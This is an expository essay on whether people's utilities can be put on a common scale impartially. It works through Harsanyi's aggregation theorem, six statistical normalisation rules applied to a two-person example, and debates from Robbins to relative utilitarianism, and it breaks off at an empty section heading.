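# Whether stakeholders' utilities can be normalised impartially

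## Why people's utilities have no common scale

Social choice theory studies how a group can decide from its members' preferences. One old and natural procedure, both in this field and in welfare economics, is to add up the members' utilities. Each person has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options that person likes better. The procedure sums these numbers for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Governments do something close to this when they weigh a policy's benefits for some people against its harms to others. Developers face the same task when they build an AI system that must act for many users.

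Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, which their preferences do not provide. Anyone who wants to add them must therefore adopt a normalisation, a rule that fixes the unit of each person's utility function. The best-known rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited this idea in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. The rule seems even-handed between stakeholders, the people whose preferences are to count, but so do other rules that can produce a different decision from the same preferences. The dispute is over whether any of these rules is impartial, or whether choosing one always amounts to deciding how much each person's interests count.

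Before this difficulty arose, classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness, so summing it was the obvious thing to do. Economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto attacked the assumption that anyone could measure such amounts and compare them between people. Abram Bergson proposed replacing the sum with a general "social welfare function", whose mathematical form would depend on a person's own value judgments. The economist John Harsanyi returned to the sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starting from utility numbers derived from people's choices between gambles.

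### From gambles to numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben must together choose one of four options, a, b, c and d. Ana's utilities for them are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1, 10 and 5. Although both lists run from 0 to 10, whether the numbers are comparable depends on how they were obtained.

A ranking alone could not have produced Ben's utilities. Ben likes c best, then d, then b, then a, and the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 represent that order just as well as 1000, 3, 2, 1. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gets more information from Ben's preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses pieces of fruit to explain how to construct utilities from such preferences, and the same steps work for Ben's four options.

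We can measure Ben's utilities by assigning 1 to Ben's favourite option, c, and 0 to Ben's least favourite, a. To place d, we offer Ben a choice between d for certain and a gamble that yields c with probability p and a otherwise. Ben takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and takes d if p is close to 0. The utility of d is the value of p at which Ben is indifferent between the two. If this method gives 0.5 for d and 0.1 for b, multiplying all four utilities by ten gives 0 for a, 1 for b, 10 for c and 5 for d.

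Unlike bare rankings, numbers built this way give each gamble a utility equal to the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. For example, a gamble might give Ben an even chance of b or d. He is indifferent between b and a 10% chance of c (with a otherwise), and between d and a 50% chance of c (with a otherwise). Replacing b and d with these equivalents gives him a chance of c equal to half of 10% plus half of 50%, which is 30%. The gamble's utility on the 0-to-1 scale is therefore 0.3, halfway between the utilities of b (0.1) and d (0.5).

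All this works only if Ben's preferences satisfy four axioms. He must be able to rank any two prospects (completeness), and his rankings must not go in circles (transitivity). Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed, which is why the tipping-point probability exists. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side Ben prefers, which permits the substitutions in the last paragraph. Real people sometimes break these axioms, for instance because they love danger. Harsanyi knew this and was prepared to rely instead on the preferences people would show with full information and perfect logic.

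Economists call the result a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved the first theorem of this kind in 1944. It is unique only up to a positive affine change:

new utility = m × old utility + t, where m is any positive number and t is any number at all.

This is because the two endpoints were chosen freely. If Ben's scale had put a at 20 and c at 70, the tipping points of 0.1 and 0.5 would have put b at 25 and d at 45, and these numbers would describe the same preferences. The two scales are related like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and degree sizes but measure the same temperatures. Other changes do not preserve the description. For example, squaring the 0-to-1 numbers keeps the order of the options but lowers d to 0.25, while an even chance of c or a still averages 0.5. The squared numbers would therefore imply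 that Ben prefers the gamble to d, when he is indifferent between them.

The endpoints need not be the best and worst things imaginable. If a fifth option, e, were added, and Ben were indifferent between c for certain and an 80% chance of e with a 20% chance of a, then e would get 1/0.8 = 1.25 on the scale where a is 0 and c is 1. Ben's other numbers could stay the same.

Numbers of this sort can be used to compare one person's gains and losses. Ben's step up from b to c is nine times the step from a to b, and this ratio is the same on every admissible scale (9 to 1 on the original one, 45 to 5 on the other). More generally, statements about which of a person's utility differences is larger remain true under any positive affine change to that person's numbers (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). Statements comparing two people's differences may not, because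 each person's scale can change separately. Whether Ana appears to lose more than Ben gains in going from b to c therefore depends on the scales chosen. Her numbers fall by 10 while his rise by 9, but multiplying his numbers by a hundred, which describes him just as accurately, makes his rise 900.

Harsanyi pointed out that even two people with identical preferences over every gamble could have different levels of utility, because preferences fix neither the zero point nor the scale. An interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person gains more than another or is better off, therefore requires something besides the two people's preferences.

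Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, show that adding people's utilities requires a common unit but no common zero. The ranking of options by total utility stays the same if every person i's utility uᵢ becomes tᵢ + m × uᵢ, where the shift tᵢ may differ from person to person but the positive multiplier m must be the same for everyone. The shifts add the same constant to every option's total, so they cannot change the ranking, whereas multipliers that differed between people could.

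Without comparisons between people, there is no satisfactory way to judge options purely by how people fare in them. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows this for methods whose only input is each person's ranking. Blackorby and Bossert recall that Amartya Sen extended the result in 1970 to gamble-based utility numbers that are not compared between people.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Why add at all, and not multiply, or look only at the worst-off person? Harsanyi's answer was a theorem, which Mongin (1994) counted among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. It starts from three assumptions. Each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The collective ranking of gambles satisfies them too. And a Pareto condition links the two: if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the collective ranking treats them as equally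 good. It follows that the utility function W for the collective ranking must have the form

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights.

In this original version a weight could be zero or negative, and Harsanyi noted that excluding negative weights takes one more postulate. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a modern statement with a stronger Pareto condition, under which a gamble that is at least as good for everybody is at least as good collectively, and is collectively better if it is also better for somebody. All the weights are then positive. They are also unique once someone has chosen a utility function for each person, provided that for each person there is a pair of gambles that only that person cares about choosing between. This is true of Ana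 and Ben. Only Ben cares whether the outcome is a or b, and only Ana cares about the choice between d for certain and an even chance of a or c, since Ben's utility is 5 either way.

The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how in a two-person case. Imagine a separate benefit that Ana might receive and another that Ben might receive. One coin toss gives both benefits on heads and neither on tails. Another toss gives Ana's benefit on heads and Ben's on tails. Seen from Ana's position the two tosses are the same, a 50% chance of the benefit, and likewise from Ben's. Both people are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good collectively. Since the collective ranking also follows expected utility,

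½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ana's only) + ½W(Ben's only).

If W(neither) is set to zero, the collective value of the two benefits together is the sum of their separate values. In cases that affect only Ana, the strong Pareto condition makes the collective ranking agree with Ana's, including over gambles, so W must be a fixed multiple of Ana's utility. This multiple is Ana's weight, and the same reasoning gives Ben's. This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Other proofs avoid this assumption, but they require some unintuitive linear algebra, and their weights may not be unique.

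Critics dispute the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, in particular the use of independence for collective rankings and the application of the Pareto condition to gambles as well as to final outcomes. Another objection, raised by Sen in 1976 and later formalised by John Weymark, grants the premises but questions what the theorem establishes. Expected utility theory constrains only how a person ranks gambles, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are one convenient way to represent that ranking. They need not measure how well the person's life goes. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Then giving two people five units of well-being each produces a higher sum of utilities than giving one person ten and the other none (about 4.47 against 3.16), although total well-being is ten in both cases. A sum of utilities would then favour the worse off, and would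 not be utilitarianism in Bentham's sense.

The objection seems right, and defenders of Harsanyi usually answer it by arguing separately that utility corresponds to well-being. But the objection does not affect the problem of units. Whatever the numbers measure, the theorem requires weights that it does not supply.

### Rescaling as reweighting

The weights and the units turn out to be the same thing under two descriptions. For any positive number m,

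w × u = (w ÷ m) × (m × u).

Multiplying a person's utilities by m changes the totals in the same way as multiplying that person's weight by m, so dividing the weight by m cancels the change. With equal weights, Ana's and Ben's original utilities give totals of 10, 11, 10 and 5 for a, b, c and d, so b wins. Ben's utilities can be doubled to 0, 2, 20 and 10 and still describe the same preferences accurately, but the totals then become 10, 12, 20 and 10, and c wins. Keeping Ben's original utilities and giving Ben a weight of 2 produces the same totals.

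"Give everyone equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of utility, and a suitable choice of units can make any set of positive weights equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make such a choice at the end of their proof. Having derived a weighted sum, they choose utility scales "with the weights built in", which leaves an unweighted sum. Weights can also take the place of rescaling. Karni and Weymark describe an earlier paper in which Karni left the utilities unscaled and weighted each person by the inverse of the range of their utility function. This is in effect relative utilitarianism, which scales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them with equal weights.

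Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, speak of a person's "importance", which depends on both their weight and the utility function chosen for them, and stress how little Harsanyi's conditions restrict it. The conditions would allow a planner to give almost no importance to someone whose preferences display bad taste, or extra importance to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, as a kind of minority protection. Harsanyi accepted that value judgments might influence the weights, except to the extent that comparisons between people's utilities had an objective basis. He also held that anyone who satisfies the conditions must act as if making such comparisons, whether or not there are facts that could make the comparisons correct.

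With two people, a single number captures everything the theorem leaves open. Let the exchange rate k be the number of Ana's raw points that one of Ben's raw points counts for. Measured in Ana's points, the totals are

- a: 10
- b: 10 + k
- c: 10k
- d: 5k

The Pareto condition rules out options a and d without any common scale. Option a loses to b because Ana likes both equally and Ben likes b more, and d loses to c for the same reason. Option c beats b when 10k is greater than 10 + k, that is, when k exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. Moving from b to c takes Ana from her best outcome to her worst and raises Ben's utility by nine tenths of the distance between his worst and best. The theorem doesn't determine whether that is a good trade.

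### Six ways to set the unit

A normalisation answers the question by formula. Each of the rules below takes some measure s of how spread out a person's utilities are and divides that person's utilities by it, so that everyone ends up with the same spread. The collective total is then Ana's utility divided by Ana's spread plus Ben's utility divided by Ben's spread. Multiplying through by Ana's spread changes no ranking and shows that

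k = Ana's spread ÷ Ben's spread.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord set out six such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true can weigh one theory's verdicts against another's, a problem with the same formal structure as comparing people's utilities. Here, u(x) is a person's utility for option x, and every option counts equally in the averages.

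- **Range**: s = max u − min u. This is the zero-one rule.
- **Variance**: s = √Σ(u(x) − mean)², summing over the options. Equal variances mean equal standard deviations, hence the square root. Dividing the sum by the number of options would make no difference to k.
- **Max minus mean**: s = max u − mean u.
- **Mean minus min**: s = mean u − min u.
- **Mean absolute deviation from the median**: s = the average of |u(x) − median| over the options.
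- **Mean absolute difference**: s = the average of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of different options.

Two of these first appeared in arguments against the zero-one rule. Sen observed that it would be equally symmetric to give everybody's worst option 0 and make everybody's utilities sum to 1, which is equivalent to mean minus min when everyone rates the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one should equalise the best and the worst rather than, say, the best and the mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord added the variance rule and the two rules based on absolute differences. None of the six can rescale the utilities of someone who is indifferent between all the options, because the spread is zero, but that person doesn't affect the choice anyway.

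For Ana, the mean and the median are both 5. Ben's mean is 4 and Ben's median is 3. The rest is arithmetic.

| Rule | Ana's spread | Ben's spread | k | Total for b | Total for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 10.00 | b |
| Variance | 10 | 7.87 | 1.27 | 11.27 | 12.70 | c |
| Max minus mean | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 10.83 | 8.33 | b |
| Mean minus min | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 12.50 | c |
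| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 5 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 11.43 | 14.29 | c |
| Mean absolute difference | 6.67 | 5.67 | 1.18 | 11.18 | 11.76 | c |

Option b wins under two of the rules and option c wins under the other four. Neither Ana's nor Ben's ranking of the options, or of gambles over them, changes between the two results.

Each rule does remove one kind of arbitrariness, the choice of raw numbers. If Ben's utilities had been recorded as 0, 100, 1000 and 500, Ben's spread would have been a hundred times larger under every rule, k would have been a hundred times smaller, and the winner in every row would have been the same. The choice of formula still matters because Ana's and Ben's utilities have different shapes. Ana has two good options and two bad ones, with nothing in between. Ben has one clear favourite, and the other three options are in the lower half of the scale. Max minus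 mean measures how far the favourite is above the average. That distance is larger for Ben (6 points against 5), so the rule shrinks Ben's numbers relative to Ana's. Mean minus min measures how far the average is above the worst option. That distance is smaller for Ben (4 against 5), so the rule enlarges Ben's numbers relative to Ana's. The range rule uses only the endpoints, so it treats the two people's raw points as equal. The variance rule and the two rules based on absolute differences scale Ben's utilities up because Ben's are less spread out overall.

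## The argument that every choice of scale is a distributive judgment

The six formulas give different results for Ana and Ben because they set different exchange rates between the two people's points, and Ben gets his favourite option only if the rate is above 10/9. Whoever picks the formula therefore determines the outcome, even without knowing anything about Ana or Ben. Many economists and philosophers have concluded from cases like this that setting the unit amounts to deciding how much each person's interests count, and so is never a purely technical matter. Their argument has four premises.

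1. People's preferences, including their preferences between gambles, leave the unit of each person's utility open.
2. Adding utilities requires a common unit.
3. Different units favour different people.
4. No value-free fact fixes the unit.

The conclusion is that

5. choosing a unit is a judgment about how to distribute benefits between people.

Critics of normalisation often take a further step:

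6. A value judgment of this kind cannot be impartial.

Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical points about expected utility and addition, and are not in dispute. Premise 3 needs a qualification, because units matter only for trade-offs, where one person gains and another loses. For example, no exchange rate can make a or d the winner for Ana and Ben, because the Pareto condition rules both out. But few decisions that affect thousands of people avoid trade-offs, so the qualification matters little for public policy.

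The conclusion could mean that every choice of unit has distributive effects, in the sense that a different choice would have helped somebody else, or that everyone who chooses a unit makes a judgment about distribution. The premises establish only the first claim. A committee might adopt the range rule because it is easy to compute, without considering who gains. To reach the second claim, we have to add that people are answerable for distributive effects they could have foreseen. That seems right for a committee that knows another formula would reverse the result.

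### Robbins on equal capacity for satisfaction

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the argument its best-known form while attacking a popular case for redistribution, which held that an extra pound brings less satisfaction to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't suffer. Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that Robbins replied that nobody can test the size of one person's satisfaction against another's, so nobody can rule out that a rich person gets more out of money than a poor one. People do compare satisfactions every day, but they make different assumptions at different times and places, and Robbins took this variety as evidence that the assumptions are conventional. In the preface to the second edition of his book making this case (Robbins 1932), he replaced the word "conventional"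 with the stronger claim that such comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact".

Robbins did not conclude that economists should stop comparing people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins wrote that the assumption of equality "comes from outside" economics and that its justification is "more ethical than scientific", in a passage quoted at length in Hammond (1991), *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*. He accepted the assumption anyway. In the same article, as quoted by Mises Wire, he professes a "provisional utilitarianism" and describes most political calculations that do not treat people as equal as "morally revolting". The article's opening paragraph describes the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". Robbins regarded treating people as equals as a value judgment,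 and the decent one to make, so he accepted something close to steps 1 to 5 without taking step 6.

The equality assumption does not settle which scale to use. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay by the economist Murray Rothbard, states the assumption as everyone having an "equal capacity for satisfaction" in similar circumstances. Rothbard objected that the phrase makes little sense, since we cannot call two capacities equal without a unit in which to measure both. A defender can reply that the assumption defines the unit, so that Ana's and Ben's capacities are equal because we scale them to be equal. This reply requires a definition of capacity. If capacity is the distance from someone's worst option to their best, the assumption gives the range rule, and b wins. If it is the total amount by which the options improve on the worst one, the assumption gives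 Sen's equally symmetric alternative, mean minus min, and c wins. An egalitarian who has made the value judgment that Robbins thought necessary must therefore make a second one, about which definition to use, before adding up utilities.

If utilities built from gambles need not measure well-being, as the Sen–Weymark critique of Harsanyi holds, then anyone who normalises has to decide which quantity to scale as well as what to divide it by. Suppose Ana's and Ben's well-being both run from 0 to 100 over some set of options. Ana judges gambles by their expected well-being, so her utility is her well-being divided by 100. Ben is cautious, and his utility is the square root of his well-being divided by 10. Both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the range rule does not change them. Yet raising Ben's well-being from 0 to 25 adds 0.5 to the total, as much as raising Ana's from 0 to 50. Raising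 Ben's from 25 to 100 also adds only 0.5, as much as raising Ana's from 50 to 100. Ben's caution about gambles therefore changes what he gets in decisions that involve no gamble.

### Whether evidence could settle the unit

Some of Robbins's critics in the 1930s attacked premise 4, that no value-free fact fixes the unit. According to Scarantino, Terence Hutchison thought economists could define comparisons between people scientifically by observing how each person reacts to stimuli. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) works out how far such tests could go. List takes utility to be something people feel and observers can only infer, and then supposes the observers have better evidence than anyone is likely to have. They know each person's preferences over options and simple gambles, and they can measure a response that grows with the size of a gain, perhaps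 neural activity or how spontaneously the person chooses.

Suppose switching from b to c produces a response of 6 in Ben, who gains, and 4 in Ana, who loses. To conclude that Ben gains more than Ana loses, we must assume that equal responses indicate equal feelings. If Ben reacts twice as strongly as Ana to the same feeling, his 6 corresponds to a 3 from her, and Ana loses more than Ben gains. Measuring more responses cannot rule this out, because if we multiply Ben's utilities by any positive number and divide the rate at which he converts utility into responses by the same number, every observation stays the same. List quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw the problem in the nineteenth century. Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and that we could never discover the difference if it applied equally in all directions.

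List then distinguishes two claims that economists had tended to treat as one. The evidence *underdetermines* a comparison if it is also consistent with a rival comparison. The comparison is *indeterminate* if there is also no fact about which rival is correct. Neither condition makes comparing people impossible. List compares the problem to translation, as the philosopher W. V. Quine described it. Everything we could observe about a foreign speaker's use of a word may fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", but translators can still translate the word because they follow conventions and prefer simple hypotheses.

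For utility, List suggests two ways to break the tie. We could pick two states, such as deprivation and having all the goods one could use, and stipulate that moving from the first to the second is an equal gain for everybody. This is in effect the range rule with morally chosen endpoints, and List calls it a normative assumption. Or we could assume that feelings produce responses in the same way in everyone, unless we find reason to think otherwise. Harsanyi defended this as normal scientific practice, arguing that if two people are alike in every relevant respect we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis".

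Harsanyi's defence threatens premise 4. Scarantino distinguishes epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from ethical and political ones, and points out that Robbins wanted to keep only the second kind out of economic science. If simplicity were enough to fix the unit, the choice would express no view about who deserves what.

Simplicity favours treating people alike when they look alike, but it gives no guidance when the observable signs conflict. If Ben's face shows more than Ana's but her pulse rises more than his, assuming that feelings and faces are linked in the same way in both people implies that Ben feels more, while assuming the same about feelings and pulse implies that Ana does. Both assumptions are equally simple. Someone also has to decide how much evidence to demand. Scarantino recalls the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that accepting any hypothesis risks an error,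 and that the risk worth running depends on how bad the error would be. If we accept on weak evidence that Ben feels things more intensely, and we are wrong, the mistake harms Ana.

Hedonists, who take pleasure and pain to be real quantities, can grant all these difficulties and still reject premise 4, because a quantity can exist without our being able to measure it. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, think that anatomical and evolutionary similarities between individuals could ground facts about whose experiences are more intense. They admit that the scientific project might fail, and that assuming similarity causes problems where people really differ and greater problems between species. If they are right, anyone who sets k is making an estimate that can be wrong.

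### Just-noticeable differences

Another proposal is to derive the unit from ordinary choices. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. Yew-Kwang Ng supported the idea with axioms in 1975, and *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives it from different axioms.

They start from an example by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Nobody can tell a cup of coffee without sugar from the same cup with one grain in it, or one grain from two, or two from three. If indifference were transitive, coffee drinkers would not care how much sugar they got. Luce therefore proposed that a person prefers x to y only when

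u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is that person's just-noticeable difference, or jnd. Psychologists typically set it at the change that people detect 75% of the time. Choices then reveal roughly how many noticeable steps separate two options, and we can compare the number of steps that Ana loses with the number that Ben gains. If we assume for simplicity that each person's jnd is the same size all along their scale, then

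k = Ana's jnd ÷ Ben's jnd.

If Ana notices a difference of one point and Ben notices half a point, k is 2 and c wins. If their sensitivities are reversed, k is one half and b wins.

Counting just-noticeable differences matches some common moral intuitions. A disabled person is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while a healthy person might not, so the disabled person has the stronger claim to the nearest space. But Argenziano and Gilboa concede that the count does not by itself determine what a society should prefer. A society could accept that one person gains two just-noticeable differences while another loses one, and still favour the person who loses.

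To get from the count to a decision, they add an axiom called Consistency, which says that when a change affects only one person, society prefers it if and only if that person does. Society has its own just noticeable difference (jnd), so a change must cross society's threshold exactly when it crosses the individual's. One jnd for Ana must then matter as much as one jnd for Ben, and the social ranking follows the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's jnd. They deliberately limit the axiom to changes that leave everyone else exactly as they were. Without this restriction, society would have to approve of taking an unnoticed cent from each of many people to make one person rich, and its preferences could form a cycle as the beneficiary changed.

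Consistency makes a distributive judgment by tying people's weight to their ability to detect differences. Someone whose senses dull with age would count for less, and it is not obvious why they should. The 75% threshold is a further choice, and moving it can change the ratio between two people's jnds unless their errors follow curves of the same shape.

Premise 4 therefore needs restating. Value-free facts that compare people may well exist, and just-noticeable differences are a good candidate, but no such fact establishes on its own that it should govern a collective decision. This follows from David Hume's principle that an "ought" cannot be derived from premises that contain only "is". The principle applies to hedonists too, since even proof that Ben's pleasures are twice as intense would not show that we should maximise the total.

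The restated premise is secure, but it sets normalisation apart from other steps in the calculation less than critics might hope. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that economists arguably make a value judgment each time they add a rationality principle, such as transitivity or independence, to construct someone's preferences. If so, values entered the calculation before anyone chose a unit.

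### Hausman's correct but unfair rule

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if people are well off to the extent that the world satisfies their preferences, there is exactly one correct way to compare their well-being, and it is unfair. Two people at the top of their preference rankings both have everything they want, so they must be equally well off. The same is true of two people at the bottom, who have nothing they want. To say that Ana is worse off at the bottom of her ranking than Ben is at the bottom of his, we would have to bring in something other than preference satisfaction, such as how bad she feels. If people's utilities have upper and lower limits, the zero-one rule follows without any premise about fairness.

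Hausman's endpoints are the best and worst of everything a person has conceived, which may be far better or worse than any of the options being considered. Suppose the four options span a quarter of Ana's full scale and half of Ben's. Each of Ben's points is then worth two of Ana's, so c wins, whereas the range rule applied to the four options alone selects b.

One objection to the rule is that it counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because the same life is lower in their ranking. Hausman used objections like this to argue that well-being cannot be preference satisfaction, because the only correct way to compare satisfaction is ethically unacceptable.

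In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. Hausman also relied on the principle that a conception of well-being is untenable unless it allows ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub argues that this principle, if correct, would undermine other plausible conceptions too.

The Sen–Weymark critique suggests another weak point. Even if everyone is equally satisfied at the top of the scale and equally satisfied at the bottom, a utility of 0.5 means "half satisfied" only if choices between gambles measure satisfaction and not also attitudes to risk. Otherwise, two people with the same utility between the endpoints, where people nearly always are, may not be equally satisfied.

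### Comparison by convention

In their 2020 book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, which Browning and Veit review, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms deny that there is a true unit to find. They think people have always relied on implicit conventions, and they propose to make the process explicit. People would talk and agree on multipliers for converting between their units. Researchers could then measure how many units of pleasure each person gets from some resource, convert them at the agreed rates and add them up. The resulting comparisons have "a moral status rather than a factual one". More than one convention could be stable, and none would be truer than the others.

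In 1933 R. W. Souter objected to Robbins that every science, including mathematics, rests on conventions. But most scientific conventions favour nobody. Switching from metres to feet doesn't change which of two people is taller, whereas raising k from 1 to 2 means Ana no longer gets her preferred option. If the choice between b and c were the only one Ana and Ben would ever face, they would have no reason to agree on a rate, since Ana wants any rate below 10/9 and Ben any rate above it. They have a reason if they expect many decisions and would rather settle on a rate once than argue each time. The rate they reach depends, according to Narens and Skyrms, on their intentions, including how far they wish each other well or hope to exploit each other, so they may agree on an unfair one.

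### Five senses of "impartial"

Whether step 6 is true, that a value judgment of this kind cannot be impartial, depends on the meaning of the word.

If "impartial" means value-free, step 6 is true by definition, and no method of collective choice would be impartial. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to do without interpersonal comparisons. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a policy whenever the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they paid. As Scarantino relates, Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal could both pass this test. Ian Little added in 1950 that recommending whatever passes the test is already a value judgment.

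"Impartial" can also mean anonymous, in the sense that swapping who holds which preferences leaves the collective ranking unchanged. Any formula that applies to everyone alike meets this condition. Let s be any measure of spread calculated only from a person's own utilities. A person whose utility for option x is u(x) contributes u(x) ÷ s to that option's total. If Ana and Ben swap preferences, they also swap contributions, so every total stays the same.

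All six formulas are therefore anonymous, and so are countless others. For instance, we could define each person's spread as a weighted average of the range measure and the variance measure. Ana's spread is 10 on both, while Ben's is 10 on the range measure and 7.87 on the variance measure. Option b wins if the range measure gets more than about 53% of the weight, and c wins if it gets less. Every choice of weights gives an anonymous formula, so we cannot use anonymity to choose between them. Even a rule that halves the weight given to anybody whose favourite is c would be anonymous.

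Anonymity does rule out giving Ben extra weight because he is Ben, or because of his family or rank. Ruling this out is a value judgment, and it is impartial in an ordinary sense of the word, so step 6 is false as a general claim.

A more demanding sense of impartiality is equal say, which requires each person's preferences to have the same influence on the decision. This standard can distinguish between anonymous formulas, but only after someone has said how to measure influence. The argument does not rule out that a value judgment could meet this standard.

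No rule can be neutral between theories of distribution where those theories disagree, though some critics want this. One adviser might want the greatest total pleasure, another might give priority to whoever is worst off, and a third might refuse to reward anyone for being sensitive. If they disagree about b and c, choosing either one goes against at least one adviser. Adding utilities already favours some theories over others, since the adviser who looks only at the worst-off person would not add.

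The remaining sense is acceptability to everyone, which depends heavily on what people know when they are asked to accept a formula. If Ana and Ben have already seen the options, Ana has a selfish reason to reject every formula that sets k above 10/9, and Ben has a selfish reason to reject the rest. People who must choose a formula before knowing which decisions they will face have fewer such reasons, and Steps 1 to 5 do not show that they would fail to agree.

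### What a normalisation is for

Some disputes about formulas persist because the two sides want different things from a scale. For a hedonist, a normalisation is an estimate of a true comparison. The range rule is then the hypothesis that the distance from worst to best is the same for everybody. This may be a sensible first guess about strangers, but evidence that Ben feels things more strongly would count against it. Calling the estimate unfair would not be an objection, because it is meant only to be accurate.

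Others use a normalisation to adjust the true comparison for the sake of fairness. They might accept that Ben feels everything twice as strongly as Ana and still refuse to give him twice the weight. They worry about a utility monster, someone so sensitive that maximising the total would mean giving them nearly everything. The scale is deliberately inaccurate, so its inaccuracy is no objection to this use. A better objection is that equal ranges can be unfair. If Ana is choosing between ice-cream flavours and Ben between treatments for a serious illness, the range rule gives her favourite flavour as much weight as his best treatment.

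Narens and Skyrms want a scale that lets people reach agreement where there is no true comparison of their utilities to estimate or correct. Such a scale can be arbitrary and still succeed, as long as people can accept it and nobody was coerced into doing so.

These aims can conflict even when everyone has the same information. If Ben's points turned out to be twice as intense as Ana's, someone trying to estimate the true comparison would set k at 2 and choose c. Someone who equalises ranges for fairness would have no reason to change k from 1 and would still choose b.

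## Deriving the scale from symmetry axioms

Anonymity rules out favouritism towards named people, but it leaves countless formulas that disagree about b and c. Economists have tried adding conditions until only one formula remains. Such a theorem proves that one formula, and no other, meets every condition. Anyone who accepts the conditions must accept the formula, apparently without choosing a unit. Karni and Weymark list six such theorems for relative utilitarianism and add a seventh. If the conditions in any of these theorems were plainly impartial, b would be the impartial choice for Ana and Ben.

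Harsanyi's aggregation theorem cannot single out a formula by itself, because it applies to one fixed set of preferences and allows any weights. Most later theorems cover every possible combination of preferences and add conditions that relate the collective ranking for one combination to the ranking for another.

### Redundant options

Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on a strict condition of this sort, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its usual form, it lets society's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) illustrates how much this excludes. Suppose one person's utilities for three prospects x, y and z are 1, 0 and α, and another person's are 0, 1 and α. Neither person's ranking changes as α moves between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the same collective ranking throughout.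 Yet for both people, z is almost as bad as the worst prospect when α is close to 0, and almost as good as the best when α is close to 1. It seems reasonable to rank z last in the first case and first in the second.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened the condition to allow for such differences in intensity. The reason, given in a quotation that opens their abstract, is that we have to look at how two people compare x and y with other options to know that one prefers x to y more strongly than the other prefers y to x.

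Under their replacement, society ignores only redundant options. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the remaining options that everyone considers exactly as good. If two combinations of preferences agree about every gamble over a core group of options, and all the other options are redundant in both, society must rank the core the same way in both. The other main conditions are anonymity, a weak form of monotonicity (roughly, when a person's preferences shift in favour of an option, society's should not shift against it) and an intricate continuity requirement. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many other people share their preferences. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets all the conditions.

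The redundancy condition eliminates five of the six formulas. Add two options, f and g, to Ana and Ben's list, and suppose both regard f and g as exactly as good as c. Variance normalisation then gives an exchange rate k of 1.10, just below the threshold of 10/9, and b wins. If they regard f and g as exactly as good as d instead, k is 1.45 and c wins. Neither has changed their mind about a, b, c or d, so variance normalisation violates the condition. The other four formulas that average over the options also give different exchange rates in the two cases. Range normalisation gives a k of 1 in both, because a redundant option is never better than a person's best remaining option or worse than their worst.

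This is an advantage, because nobody should be able to change a decision by listing the same option three times under different names. But the condition concerns how to count options rather than how to treat people, and all six formulas already treat Ana and Ben alike.

### Exchange rates revealed by a planner

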